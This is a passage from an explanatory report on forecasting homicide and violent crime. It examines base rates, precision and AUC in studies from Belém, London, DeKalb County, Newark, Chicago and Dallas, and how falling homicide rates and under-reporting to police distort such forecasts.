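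Monthly homicide counts for single neighbourhoods fall far short of 30. Belém has roughly 87 killings a month, little more than one per neighbourhood, so a forecaster would have to combine about a third of the city to reach 30. London's 97 knife killings come to about eight a month for the whole city, and chance alone would put a forecast of that total off by about 28%. Non-fatal stabbings are easier to forecast because London has about 290 a month, but a forecaster would still have to combine about 500 of the small areas to reach 30.

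This limit applies to forecasts of how many people will be killed. Ranking areas by risk is easier because it pools evidence from many areas. Massey et al. could estimate the 1% risk in areas without a stabbing fairly closely because there were 2,787 of them, but 30 killings are far too few to estimate the risk of any single area.

The type of crime matters as much as the size of the area. *Fifteen Minutes per Day Keeps the Violence Away*, a study of foot patrols in the English county of Bedfordshire, applied the London method to serious youth violence, which is more frequent than knife murder. The researchers used each area's record over the previous 90 days to estimate the chance of another such crime in the next 30. The estimate was 90% in three of the county's 355 areas. The London and Bedfordshire areas are the same kind of census unit, so the difference comes mainly from the type of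 crime being forecast.

*Comparing Machine Learning-Based Crime Predictions Across Micro-Geographic Units* compares burglary forecasts that always flagged 5% of the street network. Flagging individual stretches of street generally caught more burglaries than flagging grid squares, but also produced many more false alarms. Squares of 0.16 square kilometres gave the best balance, but even their F1 score, an average of precision and sensitivity that is low if either one is low, was only 0.22 out of 1.

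Boundaries can also hide a dangerous place. Bowen, Mercer Kollar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ability of crime, demographic and business data to forecast areas of increased violence* that a hot spot on the line between two areas may be split between them, so that neither looks especially violent. Moving the line slightly would put all the hot spot's crimes in one area.

### Other cities, other questions

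Forecasts from other American cities have much higher precision than London's, but they predict different things. The table lists two of them alongside the forecasts for Belém and London.

| Place | Unit | What the model forecasts | Base rate | Sensitivity | Precision | Precision ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belém | Neighbourhood, one month | At least one homicide | 52% | 76% | 77% | 1.5 |
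| London, areas with 6 or more stabbings | Small census area, one year | A knife killing | 2% | 6% | 15% | 7 |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | Census block group, one month | Four or more violent crimes | 4.3% | 43% | 52% | 12 |
| Newark, New Jersey, top 10% flagged | 1,000-foot square, one month | At least one aggravated assault or homicide | 9% | 39% | 36% | 4 |

The base rate limits the scores in the last column, because precision cannot exceed 100%. In Belém, where the base rate is 52%, even a perfect model would score only 1.9. The model for DeKalb County, part of the Atlanta area, scores far higher, partly because its target is rarer, which raises the maximum possible score.

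Bowen and colleagues, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an Atlanta hospital and the county police, wanted to help health agencies decide where to send outreach workers. They divided the county into 279 block groups of about 1,800 residents each and defined a violent month as one in the top 5%, with four or more homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults combined. They trained a random forest on data from 2013 and used it to forecast 2014, when 144 of 3,348 block-group months were violent. The model flagged about 120 block-group months and was right about a little over half of them, compared with about 5% for flags placed at random.

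These months kept occurring in the same places. Only 52 of the 279 block groups had one in 2014, so a model that learned which places were chronically violent could do well without learning anything about timing. The county's crime records alone gave a precision of 50.4% and a sensitivity of 43.1%. Adding census data and a list of businesses such as liquor stores and pawn shops raised these only to 52.1% and 43.4%.

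The model using only census data found more of the violent months, 71.5%, but its precision was 27.7%. The strongest census inputs were signs of poverty, such as the number of people receiving food stamps, and large parts of the county were poor without being violent. The choice of algorithm mattered more than in Belém. Logistic regression had almost the same precision as the forest, 49.3%, but found only 25.7% of the violent months.

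The DeKalb result is only partly encouraging for homicide forecasting. It shows that police records can identify small places where violence of some kind is likely in the next month. But most of the crimes counted in the 52% precision were not homicides, and the paper gives no precision for homicide alone.

More recent work has the same limitation. *From Data to Action* (Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana, 2026) compared eight forecasting methods for Newark, using records from 2020 to 2023. It merged homicide with aggravated assault, and at least one of the two occurred in about 9% of square-months (one map square in one month). When the best model flagged the riskiest tenth of square-months, it caught 39% of those where either crime occurred, and 36% of its flags were right. With a lower cut-off it caught 85%, but the share of correct flags fell to 23%. The paper concluded that a city could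 hardly allocate resources based on the forecasts alone.

They also explain that a forecaster can make a model look better than it is by reporting precision only for the top 1% or 5% of areas. Most cities have a few places where violence is so frequent that almost any method will flag them, and the reported precision will reflect these easy cases. For this reason, they rank models mainly by the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen square with a crime than to a randomly chosen square without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

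AUC ignores how rare the crimes are, because it compares one square that had a crime with one that didn't. Newark's best model has an AUC of 0.86, yet nearly two-thirds of its flags were wrong even when it flagged only the riskiest tenth. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana recommend reading AUC together with a curve that plots precision against sensitivity. On Newark's curve, precision is about 30% when the model catches half of the violent months.

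### What "90% accurate" meant in Chicago

The best-known figure in this field is also an AUC. In 2022, researchers at the University of Chicago published a model that forecasts crime about a week ahead in squares roughly 1,000 feet across. Wray (2022) reported in *Algorithm reignites debate on crime prediction* that the model could predict future crimes with "around 90 percent accuracy". The researchers had reported an average AUC of about 90%, which means that, given one square and day with a crime and another without, the model scores the first higher about nine times in ten. The figure is not the share of forecasts that come true, though a reader would naturally take it that way.

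The published precision was much lower. For violent crime in Chicago, it was at most 46% at any cut-off, so more than half of the model's flags were false alarms. The researchers also reported an accuracy of 94% for violent crime, meaning the share of all forecasts that were right. But violent crimes occurred in only 7.7% of the combinations of day and square, so a model that never forecast one would have been right about 92% of the time.

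Two choices made the test easier. When calculating the AUC, the researchers counted a forecast as correct if a crime happened on the predicted day or on the day before or after. With crimes on 7.7% of days, a forecast for a randomly chosen day would count as correct about 21% of the time, assuming that the days are independent. The researchers also left out squares where police had recorded crimes on fewer than 5% of days. This made the computation manageable, but the results do not cover the parts of Chicago with the least recorded crime.

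None of these figures measures homicide alone. The researchers grouped homicide with assault and battery, which are far more common, under violent crime. Ishanu Chattopadhyay, the study's senior author, told Wray that the model could show where, within two blocks, the risk of a homicide was high in a week's time. The published results do not test that claim, because a model that forecast assaults well could have the same AUC even if it forecast homicides badly.

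The researchers also used the model to look for bias in how police respond to crime, which depends less on the model's precision. They modelled arrests separately from crimes, then raised the crime rate in the model by 10% to see how predicted arrests would change. Predicted arrests rose by about 15% in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell by more than 30% in the rest of the city. The researchers attributed this to police having limited resources and, when crime rises, giving priority to wealthy areas at the expense of poor ones.

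A simulation can reflect quirks of the model, so they also checked the original records for 2014 to 2017. Crime in Chicago rises between February and the summer, and it rose by similar percentages in rich and poor areas. Relative to the city average, however, arrests per crime rose in the wealthier areas and fell in the others. This makes the finding more credible.

The evidence for why this happens is weaker. The researchers had no data on where officers were, so they inferred a shift in police resources from a shift in arrests. Arrests per crime could also fall for other reasons, for example if witnesses in poorer areas became less willing to talk to the police in summer. The researchers reported a similar pattern in seven other cities, but had no arrest data for these and relied on a predicted fall in recorded crime, an even less direct sign of what the police did.

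*Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), a study of the debate over the Chicago model, notes that the model's developers used the finding to argue for moving patrols according to need. It also reports that no police department had put the model into use, although Chattopadhyay had told Wray in 2022 that some might do so within a year. Chattopadhyay also acknowledged that if over-policing has inflated a neighbourhood's records, the algorithm "will not be able to tell". No score in this section can detect this problem. The researchers measured the model's success against those same records, so forecasts of the excess would count as correct.

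## Does the model beat a map of past violence, and does it last?

An analyst can forecast next year's killings without a model by marking on a map the neighbourhoods that had the most killings this year. Marking those with the most serious violence of any kind also works, and it gives larger and steadier counts. The Belém forest has to beat this kind of map. In a fair comparison, the map and the model flag the same number of neighbourhoods in the same months, using only records that existed on the day of the forecast. If one of them flags more places, it will catch more killings for that reason alone.

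A model that predicts no better than the map leaves a city worse off, because it costs more to maintain and is harder to question. Someone has to remove duplicate reports, keep 34 categories consistent and retrain the model as new months come in. A resident who wants to know why police flagged her neighbourhood can check a count of last year's killings, but not a prediction averaged from 100 decision trees.

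### What the Belém study leaves open

Ribeiro and colleagues compared their 11 algorithms with one another but report no comparison with last year's map. They call their results a baseline, meaning a score for later researchers to beat.

The researchers dropped the neighbourhood's name because, in some neighbourhoods, it alone predicted the label with close to 80% accuracy. This is the closest their paper comes to a simple rule. In those neighbourhoods a homicide presumably followed either most months or few of them, so giving the same answer every month would be right about four times in five. The forest's 76% covers all neighbourhoods, including the unpredictable ones, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

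How well a neighbourhood's name alone would predict homicide across Belém depends on how much homicide rates vary between neighbourhoods. If a homicide follows 80% of months in a third of neighbourhoods, 52% in another third and 24% in the rest, the average matches the city's base rate. A rule that always predicts "homicide" in the first two groups and "no homicide" in the last would be right 69% of the time, and the forest would add about seven points. If instead half the neighbourhoods are at 80% and half at 24%, the base rate is the same, but the rule is right 78% of the time and the forest adds nothing. The rule's actual accuracy could be calculated from the researchers' table with a few lines of code.

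Later figures suggest the map would be hard to beat. Chagas's *Análise da distribuição espacial das ocorrências de crimes violentos letais intencionais* lists homicides from 2020 to 2022 in the 11 Belém neighbourhoods that had the most.

| Neighbourhood | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guamá | 31 | 30 | 17 |
| Jurunas | 22 | 13 | 13 |
| Tapanã | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| Sacramenta | 14 | 10 | 11 |
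| Cabanagem | 16 | 11 | 4 |
| Condor | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Terra Firme | 7 | 14 | 9 |
| Cremação | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Marco | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Pedreira | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Telégrafo | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Whole city | 292 | 251 | 238 |

Flagging the five neighbourhoods in this table with the most killings in 2020 would have covered 70 of the 251 killings in 2021, while the best possible choice of five would have covered 79. Flagging the worst five of 2021 would have covered 59 of the 238 killings in 2022, while the best possible choice would have covered 68. In either year, a perfect model limited to five neighbourhoods would have covered only nine more killings than a map of the previous year's killings. The real gap may be somewhat larger, because Chagas lists neighbourhoods by their three-year total and a place with a single terrible year could be missing. These are also yearly figures, and a monthly forecast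 might gain more from recent events.

The map missed changes such as Cabanagem's fall from 16 killings to 4. But a model might have missed them too, since small counts vary a lot by chance. If Cabanagem's risk had fallen in line with the city's, counts as uneven as 16, 11 and 4 would occur by chance about one time in twelve, according to a chi-squared test, and the table has 11 neighbourhoods where such a result could turn up.

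### A forest against simple counts in Dallas

For robbery, there is a study that ran the comparison missing from Belém. Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020), in *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, divided Dallas into cells 200 feet square and made long-term forecasts of robberies in each. They compared a random forest with three alternatives:

- Risk terrain modelling scores a cell by its surroundings, using rules such as "within 800 feet of a subway entrance".
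- Kernel density estimation spreads each past crime over the ground around it to make a smooth map.
- Prior counts assume that each cell will have as many robberies as it had before.

The forest greatly outperformed risk terrain modelling and kernel density estimation, but only slightly outperformed prior counts. Wheeler notes in *Recent Papers on Hot Spots of Crime in Dallas* (2020), his own account of the work, that expecting past crime to repeat also beat, by a wide margin, the risk terrain software the Dallas police had been interested in buying. One reason is that the software applies the same distance to every subway entrance in the city, although most entrances are fairly safe. Another is that it gives cells few distinct risk scores, only four when there are two risk factors.

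How valuable a forecast looks therefore depends heavily on what it is compared with. A seller who compared a random forest with kernel density estimation, which is itself a map of past crime, could truthfully advertise a large improvement, but the same forest would look barely worth its cost compared with last year's counts. Even its slight lead over those counts may be a little overstated, because some of the data on shops and land use was more recent than the crimes. Wheeler and Steenbeek doubt that this matters much, since long-standing zoning laws keep such features stable.

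They also trained a forest using only each cell's map coordinates, and it still made excellent forecasts. Similarly, in parts of Belém, knowing the neighbourhood's name was most of what a forecaster needed.

Robbery is common enough that a cell's past robberies are a good guide to its future ones. Most 200-foot cells have never had a homicide, so data on other crimes could improve a homicide forecast more than a robbery forecast.

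### Other crimes as early signs in Chicago

Mohler (2014), in *Marked point process hotspot maps for homicide and gun crime prediction*, used Chicago's public crime records to improve on maps of past killings. A map drawn from a few weeks of data changes erratically because it contains so few homicides. A map drawn from several years is steadier, but it is slow to show new hot spots and leaves out near repeats, the raised risk close to a recent crime.

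Mohler's method puts the long and short views into one formula and adds other types of crime as leading indicators. In simplified form, the expected rate of killings at place s and time t is

μ(s) + Σ θ × g(distance, time elapsed),

where μ(s) is the place's long-run rate and the sum runs over earlier crimes. The weight θ depends on the type of crime, and g shrinks as a crime becomes more distant or further in the past. Suppose a block has a long-run rate of 0.010 gun homicides a month, and each nearby gun assault adds 0.006 in the following month and half as much in the month after that. Two assaults last month and one the month before raise the forecast to 0.010 + 0.012 + 0.003 = 0.025. That is two and a half times the block's usual risk, though still only one chance in 40.

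Mohler concluded that combining several years of data and many crime types produces accurate maps of gun-related crime. This is a good reason to expect the Belém forest to beat a map of killings alone, since assaults add information that a handful of homicides cannot, but a weaker reason to expect it to beat a map of all serious violence, which uses the same assaults without a model. The London ranking by earlier stabbings was a map of this second kind.

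Researchers can also mistake a marker of a dangerous place for an early sign of violence. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017), which extends Mohler's model, shows that the effects of leading indicators, near repeats and fixed features of a place get mixed up unless one model estimates them together. If a street of late-night bars has robberies and shootings all year round, a model with no information about the bars will treat the robberies as predictors of the shootings. Its forecasts will be fine as long as the bars stay open, but an unusual month of robberies there wouldn't mean a killing was more likely. Even a joint model has this problem when the data leave out something important, so a good score can't show whether the counts help predict when violence will rise or only identify a dangerous street.

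### Testing on later months

A test of a forecasting model should train it on earlier months and score it on later ones. In Belém, an analyst working on 1 January 2018 would have had every count up to December 2017. The newest rows for training would be November's, because each row's label depends on the next month's killings. The model would then use the December rows to forecast January. A month later, the analyst would add the newly labelled December rows, retrain the model and forecast February. Twelve rounds would produce about 670 forecasts. The analyst could compare these with forecasts for the same months based on a map of the preceding year's killings.

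Bowen and colleagues trained their DeKalb County model on 2013 and tested it on 2014. The Belém data were instead split 70/30 at random, so every year appeared in both the training and test sets. For a test row from June 2017, the training set had a 91% chance of including the same neighbourhood's row for May or July of that year, and a 49% chance of including both. The forest was not given neighbourhood names, but the 34 counts in each row were probably enough to identify the neighbourhood. The test therefore measured how well the forest fills gaps in a period that its training data mostly covers, which is easier than forecasting a future period.

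The random split also hid any effect of a change in the homicide rate, because the forest was tested at the base rate it had trained on. Testing the forest on the later part of those three years might not have been much harder. According to figures that Chagas reproduces, Pará, the state whose capital is Belém, had 4,223 homicides in 2016, 4,575 in 2017 and 4,528 in 2018. The number fell by a quarter in 2019, just after the training data ended.

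### When homicide falls

Belém recorded 430 homicides in 2019, 292 in 2020, 251 in 2021 and 238 in 2022, a fall of 45% in three years. The rate per 100,000 residents fell less, from 28.81 to 18.26, partly because the two rates imply very different populations, about 1.49 million and 1.30 million. The years of data behind the model were deadlier. Chagas cites a 2017 rate of 64.9 lethal violent crimes per 100,000, and Ribeiro and colleagues cite 74.3 homicides. Even the lower rate means about 75 deaths a month, compared with about 20 homicides a month in 2022.

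This lowers the base rate. If the killings of 2022 were spread randomly through the year, and the table still covered about 56 neighbourhoods, at most 27% of neighbourhood-months would have had a killing, compared with 52% in the training data. A forest trained on the old data would give probabilities that are too high.

The size of the error follows from the odds. A base rate of 52% is odds of 1.08 to 1, and 27% is odds of 0.37 to 1, about a third as high. If the crime counts in months with a homicide, and in months without one, look the same as before, the true odds behind every forecast are also about a third of what the old model gives. A forecast of 60%, or 1.5 to 1, should then be 0.51 to 1, which is 34%.

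| Forecast by the old model | True chance after the fall |
|---|---|
| 30% | 13% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 80% | 58% |

If a city kept flagging every neighbourhood with a forecast above 50%, it would be flagging places with a one-in-four chance of a killing. It would have to raise the cut-off to about 75% for a flag to mean what it did originally.

The error would be smaller if threats, robberies and assaults fell along with the killings, since lower counts would pull the forecasts down too. Recent American figures suggest that a city can't rely on this. *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities* (Lopez and Boxerman, 2026), a report for the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, found that homicide in 30 large cities fell by 18%, or 215 deaths, between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Robbery fell by 17%, but aggravated assault fell by only 2%, domestic violence rose by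 8% and drug offences rose by 12%. Not every city reported every offence, so these figures cover somewhat different groups of cities. Still, a model that relied mainly on assaults, domestic violence and drug offences would have forecast about as many killings as before.

The same report measures the link between the crimes directly as lethality, the number of homicides for every 1,000 aggravated assaults and robberies. In 17 cities, lethality fell by 23% in that one year. But *Less Frequent, More Deadly* (Council on Criminal Justice, 2025) reports an average of 18.5 for the same number of cities in 2018, followed by increases of 12% in 2019 and 31% in 2020. A model trained on 2018 data would have underestimated the danger when killings surged.

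From those figures, average lethality was about 28 in 2021, and the first half of 2026 was 45% below the first half of 2021, so roughly 15.5. At the 2021 ratio, a neighbourhood with 25 aggravated assaults and robberies a month would have an expected 0.7 killings a month, which gives about a 51% chance of at least one. At the 2026 ratio, it would have an expected 0.39, which gives a 32% chance. A forest trained in 2021 would give the same forecast in both cases because the counts are identical.

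The link between assaults and homicides also changes over decades. Council on Criminal Justice's *Homicide, Other Violent Crimes Continue to Fall Below Pre-Pandemic Levels* (2025) puts US homicides per 1,000 assaults at 2.0 in 1994 and 7.2 in 2020, using a broader count of assaults. Sometimes only the way police record crime changes. Recorded gun robberies in Chicago rose by nearly 500% between 2019 and 2020, starting abruptly in January, while all robberies fell by 2%. The Council on Criminal Justice thinks the police had probably changed how they recorded weapons. A model trained on the old records would have treated the new ones as a surge in armed crime.

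These changes affect a ranking less than a probability. Guamá had the most killings in Belém in each of the three years, even as the city's total kept falling. If risk falls by the same proportion everywhere, the forest's ranking also stays the same. The fall would then matter little to a city that sends outreach workers to the ten highest-ranked neighbourhoods, but much more to one that acts whenever a forecast passes 50%. The map is also easy to keep current, because the analyst simply redraws it each January.

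An analyst can repair the forest by retraining it on recent months, or by multiplying its odds by the ratio between the new base rate and the old, as in the worked case. Both repairs come after the base rate has changed. With 56 neighbourhoods and a base rate of 52%, about 29 neighbourhoods have a homicide in a typical month, and chance moves that number by about four either way. A sudden fall in the base rate to 27% would reduce the number to 15, which the analyst would notice within a month or two. A fall to 46% would reduce it only to 26, and the analyst would need about half a year of data to be reasonably sure that the fall wasn't due to chance.

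### Could anyone have seen the fall coming?

In September 2026 the Council on Criminal Justice asked four dozen crime scholars why US homicide had fallen so far since 2022. Over two days they considered nearly 50 possible causes and rated the contribution of each as major, limited, or negligible to none. *What's Driving the Homicide Decline?* (2026) reports the results and describes the decline as largely unexpected, with homicide well below what the long-term trend implied. Only one cause, the easing of the pandemic's social and economic disruption, got a "major" rating from a majority (57%).

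In the Council on Criminal Justice's *Leading Scholars Identify Likely Drivers of the Historic U.S. Homicide Decline* (2026), more than two-thirds of the scholars saw at least a limited contribution to the decline from each of six causes. The share was 91% for community violence intervention, in which local workers engage the people at highest risk. It was 83% for both focused deterrence, which combines offers of help with targeted enforcement, and the easing of pandemic disruption. Local government capacity followed at 75%, then proactive policing and the growth of resources relative to a shrinking high-risk population, both at 68%. More than half of the causes drew little support.

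These are votes, and a figure such as 91% combines people who think a cause was decisive with people who think it helped a little. *Homicides Are Down. Who Deserves Credit Is the Wrong Question* (Gelb, 2026), an opinion piece by the council's president, lists the common tests the scholars had to apply to each cause: whether it could plausibly reduce killings, and whether it changed at the right time, on a large enough scale and among the right people. Better trauma care, for example, would reduce killings without reducing assaults, which fits the recent figures. But deaths from gun injuries declined from 2004 to 2023, too gradually to explain a sudden drop, and the scholars split almost evenly on this cause.

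Crime counts don't directly record any of the six leading causes of the decline, so a model like Belém's could detect them only through their effect on those counts. Proactive policing may even raise some counts, such as drug arrests, while killings fall. Experts still disagree about the causes after four years of decline, so nobody could have written the right correction into a model in 2022.

Belém illustrates the same difficulty. Chagas attributes the fall partly to a truce between criminal factions, along with a shrinking young population and a state social programme launched in 2019. The country's two largest criminal organisations had broken off their agreement, and their fight over drug markets intensified in 2016 and 2017, so the forest trained on data from a gang war. In *Pará continues with municipalities outside the ranking of the most violent cities* (Macedo, 2025), an article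 for the state government's news agency, the security secretary credits investment in police staff, equipment and intelligence for the fall in crime across Pará, where lethal violent crimes dropped by 53% between 2018 and 2024. The government has an interest in that explanation, and the 34 counts cannot be used to decide between the two accounts.

### Taking the method to another city

Ribeiro and colleagues call their method "easily replicable" in other cities with the same data, but they also warn that a model trained for one region is inappropriate for an unknown one. Both statements can be true because another city could build the same kind of table and fit its own forest to it, rather than reuse the 100 trees fitted in Belém.

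Any city with monthly counts can use the same method, but its crime categories will rarely match Belém's. The 34 categories there include quarrels between neighbours and abandonment of the home, for which many police forces have no equivalent. Definitions vary even within one country. Lopez and Boxerman found usable monthly figures for motor vehicle theft in 32 of their 36 American cities, for aggravated assault in 21 and for carjacking in only seven. A city can drop the missing categories or substitute others, but the result is a new model, and Belém's 76% is not evidence of how well it will do.

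Moving the trained trees to another city is much riskier, because the same crime counts can imply very different homicide risks. In 2018, according to the Council on Criminal Justice, Arlington, Texas, had 4.4 homicides for every 1,000 aggravated assaults and robberies, while Washington, DC, had 41.4. At those rates, a neighbourhood with 25 such crimes in a month would have about a 10% chance of a homicide in Arlington and a 64% chance in Washington. A model trained in one city would be badly wrong in the other, even if it had scored well where it was trained.

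The scaling of the Belém data also makes the model hard to use in a quieter city. If Belém's highest count is 60, a month with 30 threats is scaled to 0.5. If the quieter city rescales its own counts, with a maximum of 12, a month with 6 threats also becomes 0.5, and the forest will treat it like the Belém month with 30. If the city keeps Belém's scale instead, nearly all of its months will have values near the bottom of the scale and look alike.

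A city also can't use the national trend to correct its forecast. Homicide fell in 21 of Lopez and Boxerman's 30 cities but rose by 64% in Norfolk, Virginia. ABC News' *US on track to have historically low number of homicides in 2026* (2026) reports a 55% rise in San Francisco. If Norfolk had based its forecast on the previous year's homicides and reduced it by the average fall of 18%, it would have predicted half as many homicides as occurred.

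Each city therefore has to train the model on its own records and test it against its own map on a later year. That takes several years of consistent data and enough killings to show a difference in accuracy between the two. In a city with 20 homicides a year, the forest might catch eight and the map six, and a difference of two could easily be luck.

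## What harm do recorded offences leave out?

The tests in Belém, London, DeKalb County and Newark all scored forecasts against police records. If an assault never enters those records, a model can't learn from it, and a test can't show that the model missed it.

Suppose a man's neighbour hits him with a bottle in the street. The assault adds 1 to the neighbourhood's count for that month only if the man or a witness regards it as a crime, someone tells the police, and an officer records it under the right category and with the right location.

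### From the street to the database

Most people would call a bottle attack a crime, but they are less sure about a shove outside a bar or years of threats from a partner. Many such incidents go unreported because nobody thinks of calling the police.

Other victims consider reporting the crime to the police but decide against it. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), the yearly report on the US government's survey of crime victims, lists the usual reasons: fear of reprisal, not wanting to get the offender in trouble, doubt that the police would or could help, and a feeling that the matter is personal or trivial.

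An officer then has to accept the report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) separates reporting by the public from recording by the police, and gives Kensington as an example. Middle-class residents there tend to report crimes, and the police tend to accept their reports. The police more often reject reports from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities are less willing to report. Offences are missing from the database in both of the last two cases, but the remedies would be different.

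Police forces sometimes have a motive to keep offences out of their records. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite documented cases of police discouraging victims from filing complaints in order to lower the figures for serious crime. In England and Wales, all 43 forces follow common counting rules, but inspectors found in 2014 that some followed them more closely than others. Buil-Gil, Moretti and Langton (2021), in *The accuracy of crime statistics*, report that police-recorded crime lost its status as a National Statistic that year.

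The category matters because a table like Belém's has a separate column for each type of crime. One officer may record a bottle wound as bodily injury and another as attempted murder. If two police stations classify such wounds differently, the same violence produces different counts. This may help explain why the Belém model's largest errors cluster in certain neighbourhoods.

Missing locations are usually the smallest gap in recorded offences, at least in a well-mapped city. Buil-Gil and colleagues could not locate 642 of the 87,457 crimes known to Greater Manchester Police in 2011/12, less than 1%. The published locations are not exact, because the police shift them slightly to protect victims' identities. They are accurate enough for areas of about 1,500 residents, but often not for smaller ones.

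These losses compound. For example, the police might hear of 48 of every 100 assaults, record 90% of those, put 90% of the recorded assaults in the right category, and assign 95% of the correctly categorised ones to the right neighbourhood. About 37 of the 100 assaults would then be counted in both the right category and the right neighbourhood. The first rate is close to the share of violent crime reported to police in the US, but the other rates are invented.

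### How much violence the police hear about

Estimates of unreported crime come mainly from victim surveys, in which interviewers ask a random sample of people what happened to them and whether the police found out. In the United States, victims or others reported 47.9% of violent crimes to the police in 2024, according to Tapp and Coen. The table adds figures for 2018 that Akpinar and colleagues quote from the same survey.

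| Share reported to police | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 63% | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 61% | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 38% | 41% | 40% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 25% | 46% | 24% |

Americans are unlikely to have become so much more willing to report robbery in a single year. Few people in any sample have been robbed, and in 2024 the survey put its established questions to only half its usual sample and tested new ones on the other half. The figures for simple assault, which is much more common, barely change. The table is good evidence that the police hear of most aggravated assaults and a minority of simple ones, but poor evidence of change from year to year.

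The new questions also cast doubt on the 47.9%. They picked up far more crime, especially the kinds that victims often don't report (Asher, 2026, *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*). For 2024, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives 8.2 million violent crimes under the new questions and 6.7 million under the old ones. The new estimate is 62% higher for rape and sexual assault and 30% higher for simple assault, but about the same for robbery and aggravated assault. If none of the extra crimes had been reported to the police, the share reported would be 39% instead of 48%. The true share is probably between the two.

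Truman and Tapp estimate 7.5 million violent crimes for 2025 but do not yet give the share reported to police. Only 53% of eligible households completed an interview for the new survey. People who avoid government interviewers may also avoid the police, in which case the survey would overstate the share of violent crimes that police know about.

England and Wales have a similar survey. In the 2011/12 results that Buil-Gil and colleagues use, the police knew of 39% of violent crimes against people aged 16 to 35 and 44% of those against people aged 36 to 55. Someone other than the victim had reported about a third of all the crimes that the police knew of, and officers had witnessed or otherwise discovered fewer than one in twenty. The survey leaves out drug dealing because it has no victim to interview, so crimes discovered by officers would make up a larger share of a full police database.

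Reporting is lower still in Bogotá, Colombia. In a survey by the city's chamber of commerce covering the first half of 2014, the share of crime victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts.

### When reporting differs between neighbourhoods

Unrecorded assaults distort a forecast when the share that police miss differs between places. If that share were the same everywhere, a forecast could still be accurate. A model fitted to recorded counts estimates how many recorded assaults usually go with a killing, and that estimate can be used even if each recorded assault stands for two or three real ones.

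Two invented neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, each have 100 assaults a month and an expected 0.6 killings per 100 assaults. Residents report 60% of assaults in Northside and 30% in Southside, and police record 90% of those reports, which gives 54 recorded assaults in Northside and 27 in Southside. The rest of the city consists of equal numbers of neighbourhoods like these two, so the model learns a rate of 1.2 killings per 81 recorded assaults.

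| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Assaults that happen | 100 | 100 |
| Share reported | 60% | 30% |
| Share of reports that police enter | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded assaults | 54 | 27 |
| Killings the model expects | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Forecast chance of at least one killing | 55% | 33% |
| True chance | 45% | 45% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the city flags Northside but not Southside, although they are equally dangerous. If residents of both neighbourhoods reported 45% of assaults, the police would still miss more than half of the violence, but each neighbourhood would have about 40 recorded assaults and the model would forecast the correct probability of homicide for both, which is also 45%.

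Changes in reporting can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose Southside gets a better police station, and residents begin to report 45% of assaults instead of 30%. Recorded assaults would rise by half even if violence stayed the same. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) presents a computer model of crime policy in Bolivia in which a victim's chance of reporting a crime depends on trust in institutions, fair treatment by police and protection for witnesses. Real police forces have only the reports, but the model tracks simulated crimes and reports separately, so a rise in police records after a reform does not automatically count as a rise in crime.

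Research does not support a simple rule that poor neighbourhoods always report less crime, so a city can't correct its counts using income alone. Buil-Gil and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that deprived areas and areas with many immigrants generally report less than middle-class ones. But Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which neighbourhood disadvantage was linked to the reporting of simple assaults but not of robberies or aggravated assaults. In another study they cite, assaults by Black offenders on Black victims had the highest reporting rate, 44%, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations of offender and victim race. Victims are also more likely to report if they are older or injured, or if the offender had a weapon. A city therefore has to measure its reporting rates, because it can't safely guess even the direction of the error.

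The pattern by injury suggests that counts of serious woundings are closer to the true totals than counts of threats. A forecaster could test whether a model that uses only the more serious crimes does almost as well as one that uses them all.

### Smaller areas, larger errors

Zeng, Moretti and Buil-Gil (2021), writing after criticism of Greater Manchester Police's crime data, warned that better recording systems would not make the figures for small areas reliable. If police target places where residents are more willing to report crime, they may neglect places where crime is just as common but residents report less of it.

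Buil-Gil and colleagues measured how this problem changes with the size of the area. Nobody has a complete list of crimes to compare with police records, so they simulated one. They created 503,127 artificial residents to match the 2011 census of Manchester, area by area. They then used patterns from the national victim survey to simulate how many crimes each resident suffered, given age, sex, income, education and similar characteristics, and whether the police learned of each crime. After removing crimes that happened more than 15 minutes' walk from the victim's home, they counted the remaining 452,604 crimes at four scales. The table shows the share unknown to the police.

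| Type of area | Number of areas | Average share unknown | Standard deviation between areas | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output area, about 125 households | 1,530 | 62.2% | 3.3 points | 49% and 74% |
| Lower layer area, about 1,500 people | 282 | 62.2% | 1.4 points | 57% and 66% |
| Middle layer area, about 7,200 people | 57 | 62.2% | 0.8 points | 61% and 65% |
| Ward | 32 | 62.2% | 0.6 points | 61% and 64% |

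The average is the same at every scale, but in the smallest areas a map of recorded crime partly reflects where the police happened to hear about crime. For violent crime the average was lower, at about 59%, and the spread was wider. The standard deviation was 6.2 points in output areas, 2.8 in lower layer areas and 1.5 in wards.

The London knife study used lower layer areas, but wards are closer in size to Belém's neighbourhoods, which average about 18,000 residents. The simulation therefore seems reassuring about Belém, but there are two reasons for caution.

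It counts a whole year of crime, whereas each row in the Belém table covers one month. If a neighbourhood has 50 violent crimes in a month and the police hear of each with a probability of 41%, the share they hear of has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points from chance alone. A monthly count for a large neighbourhood can be as uneven as a yearly count for a very small one.

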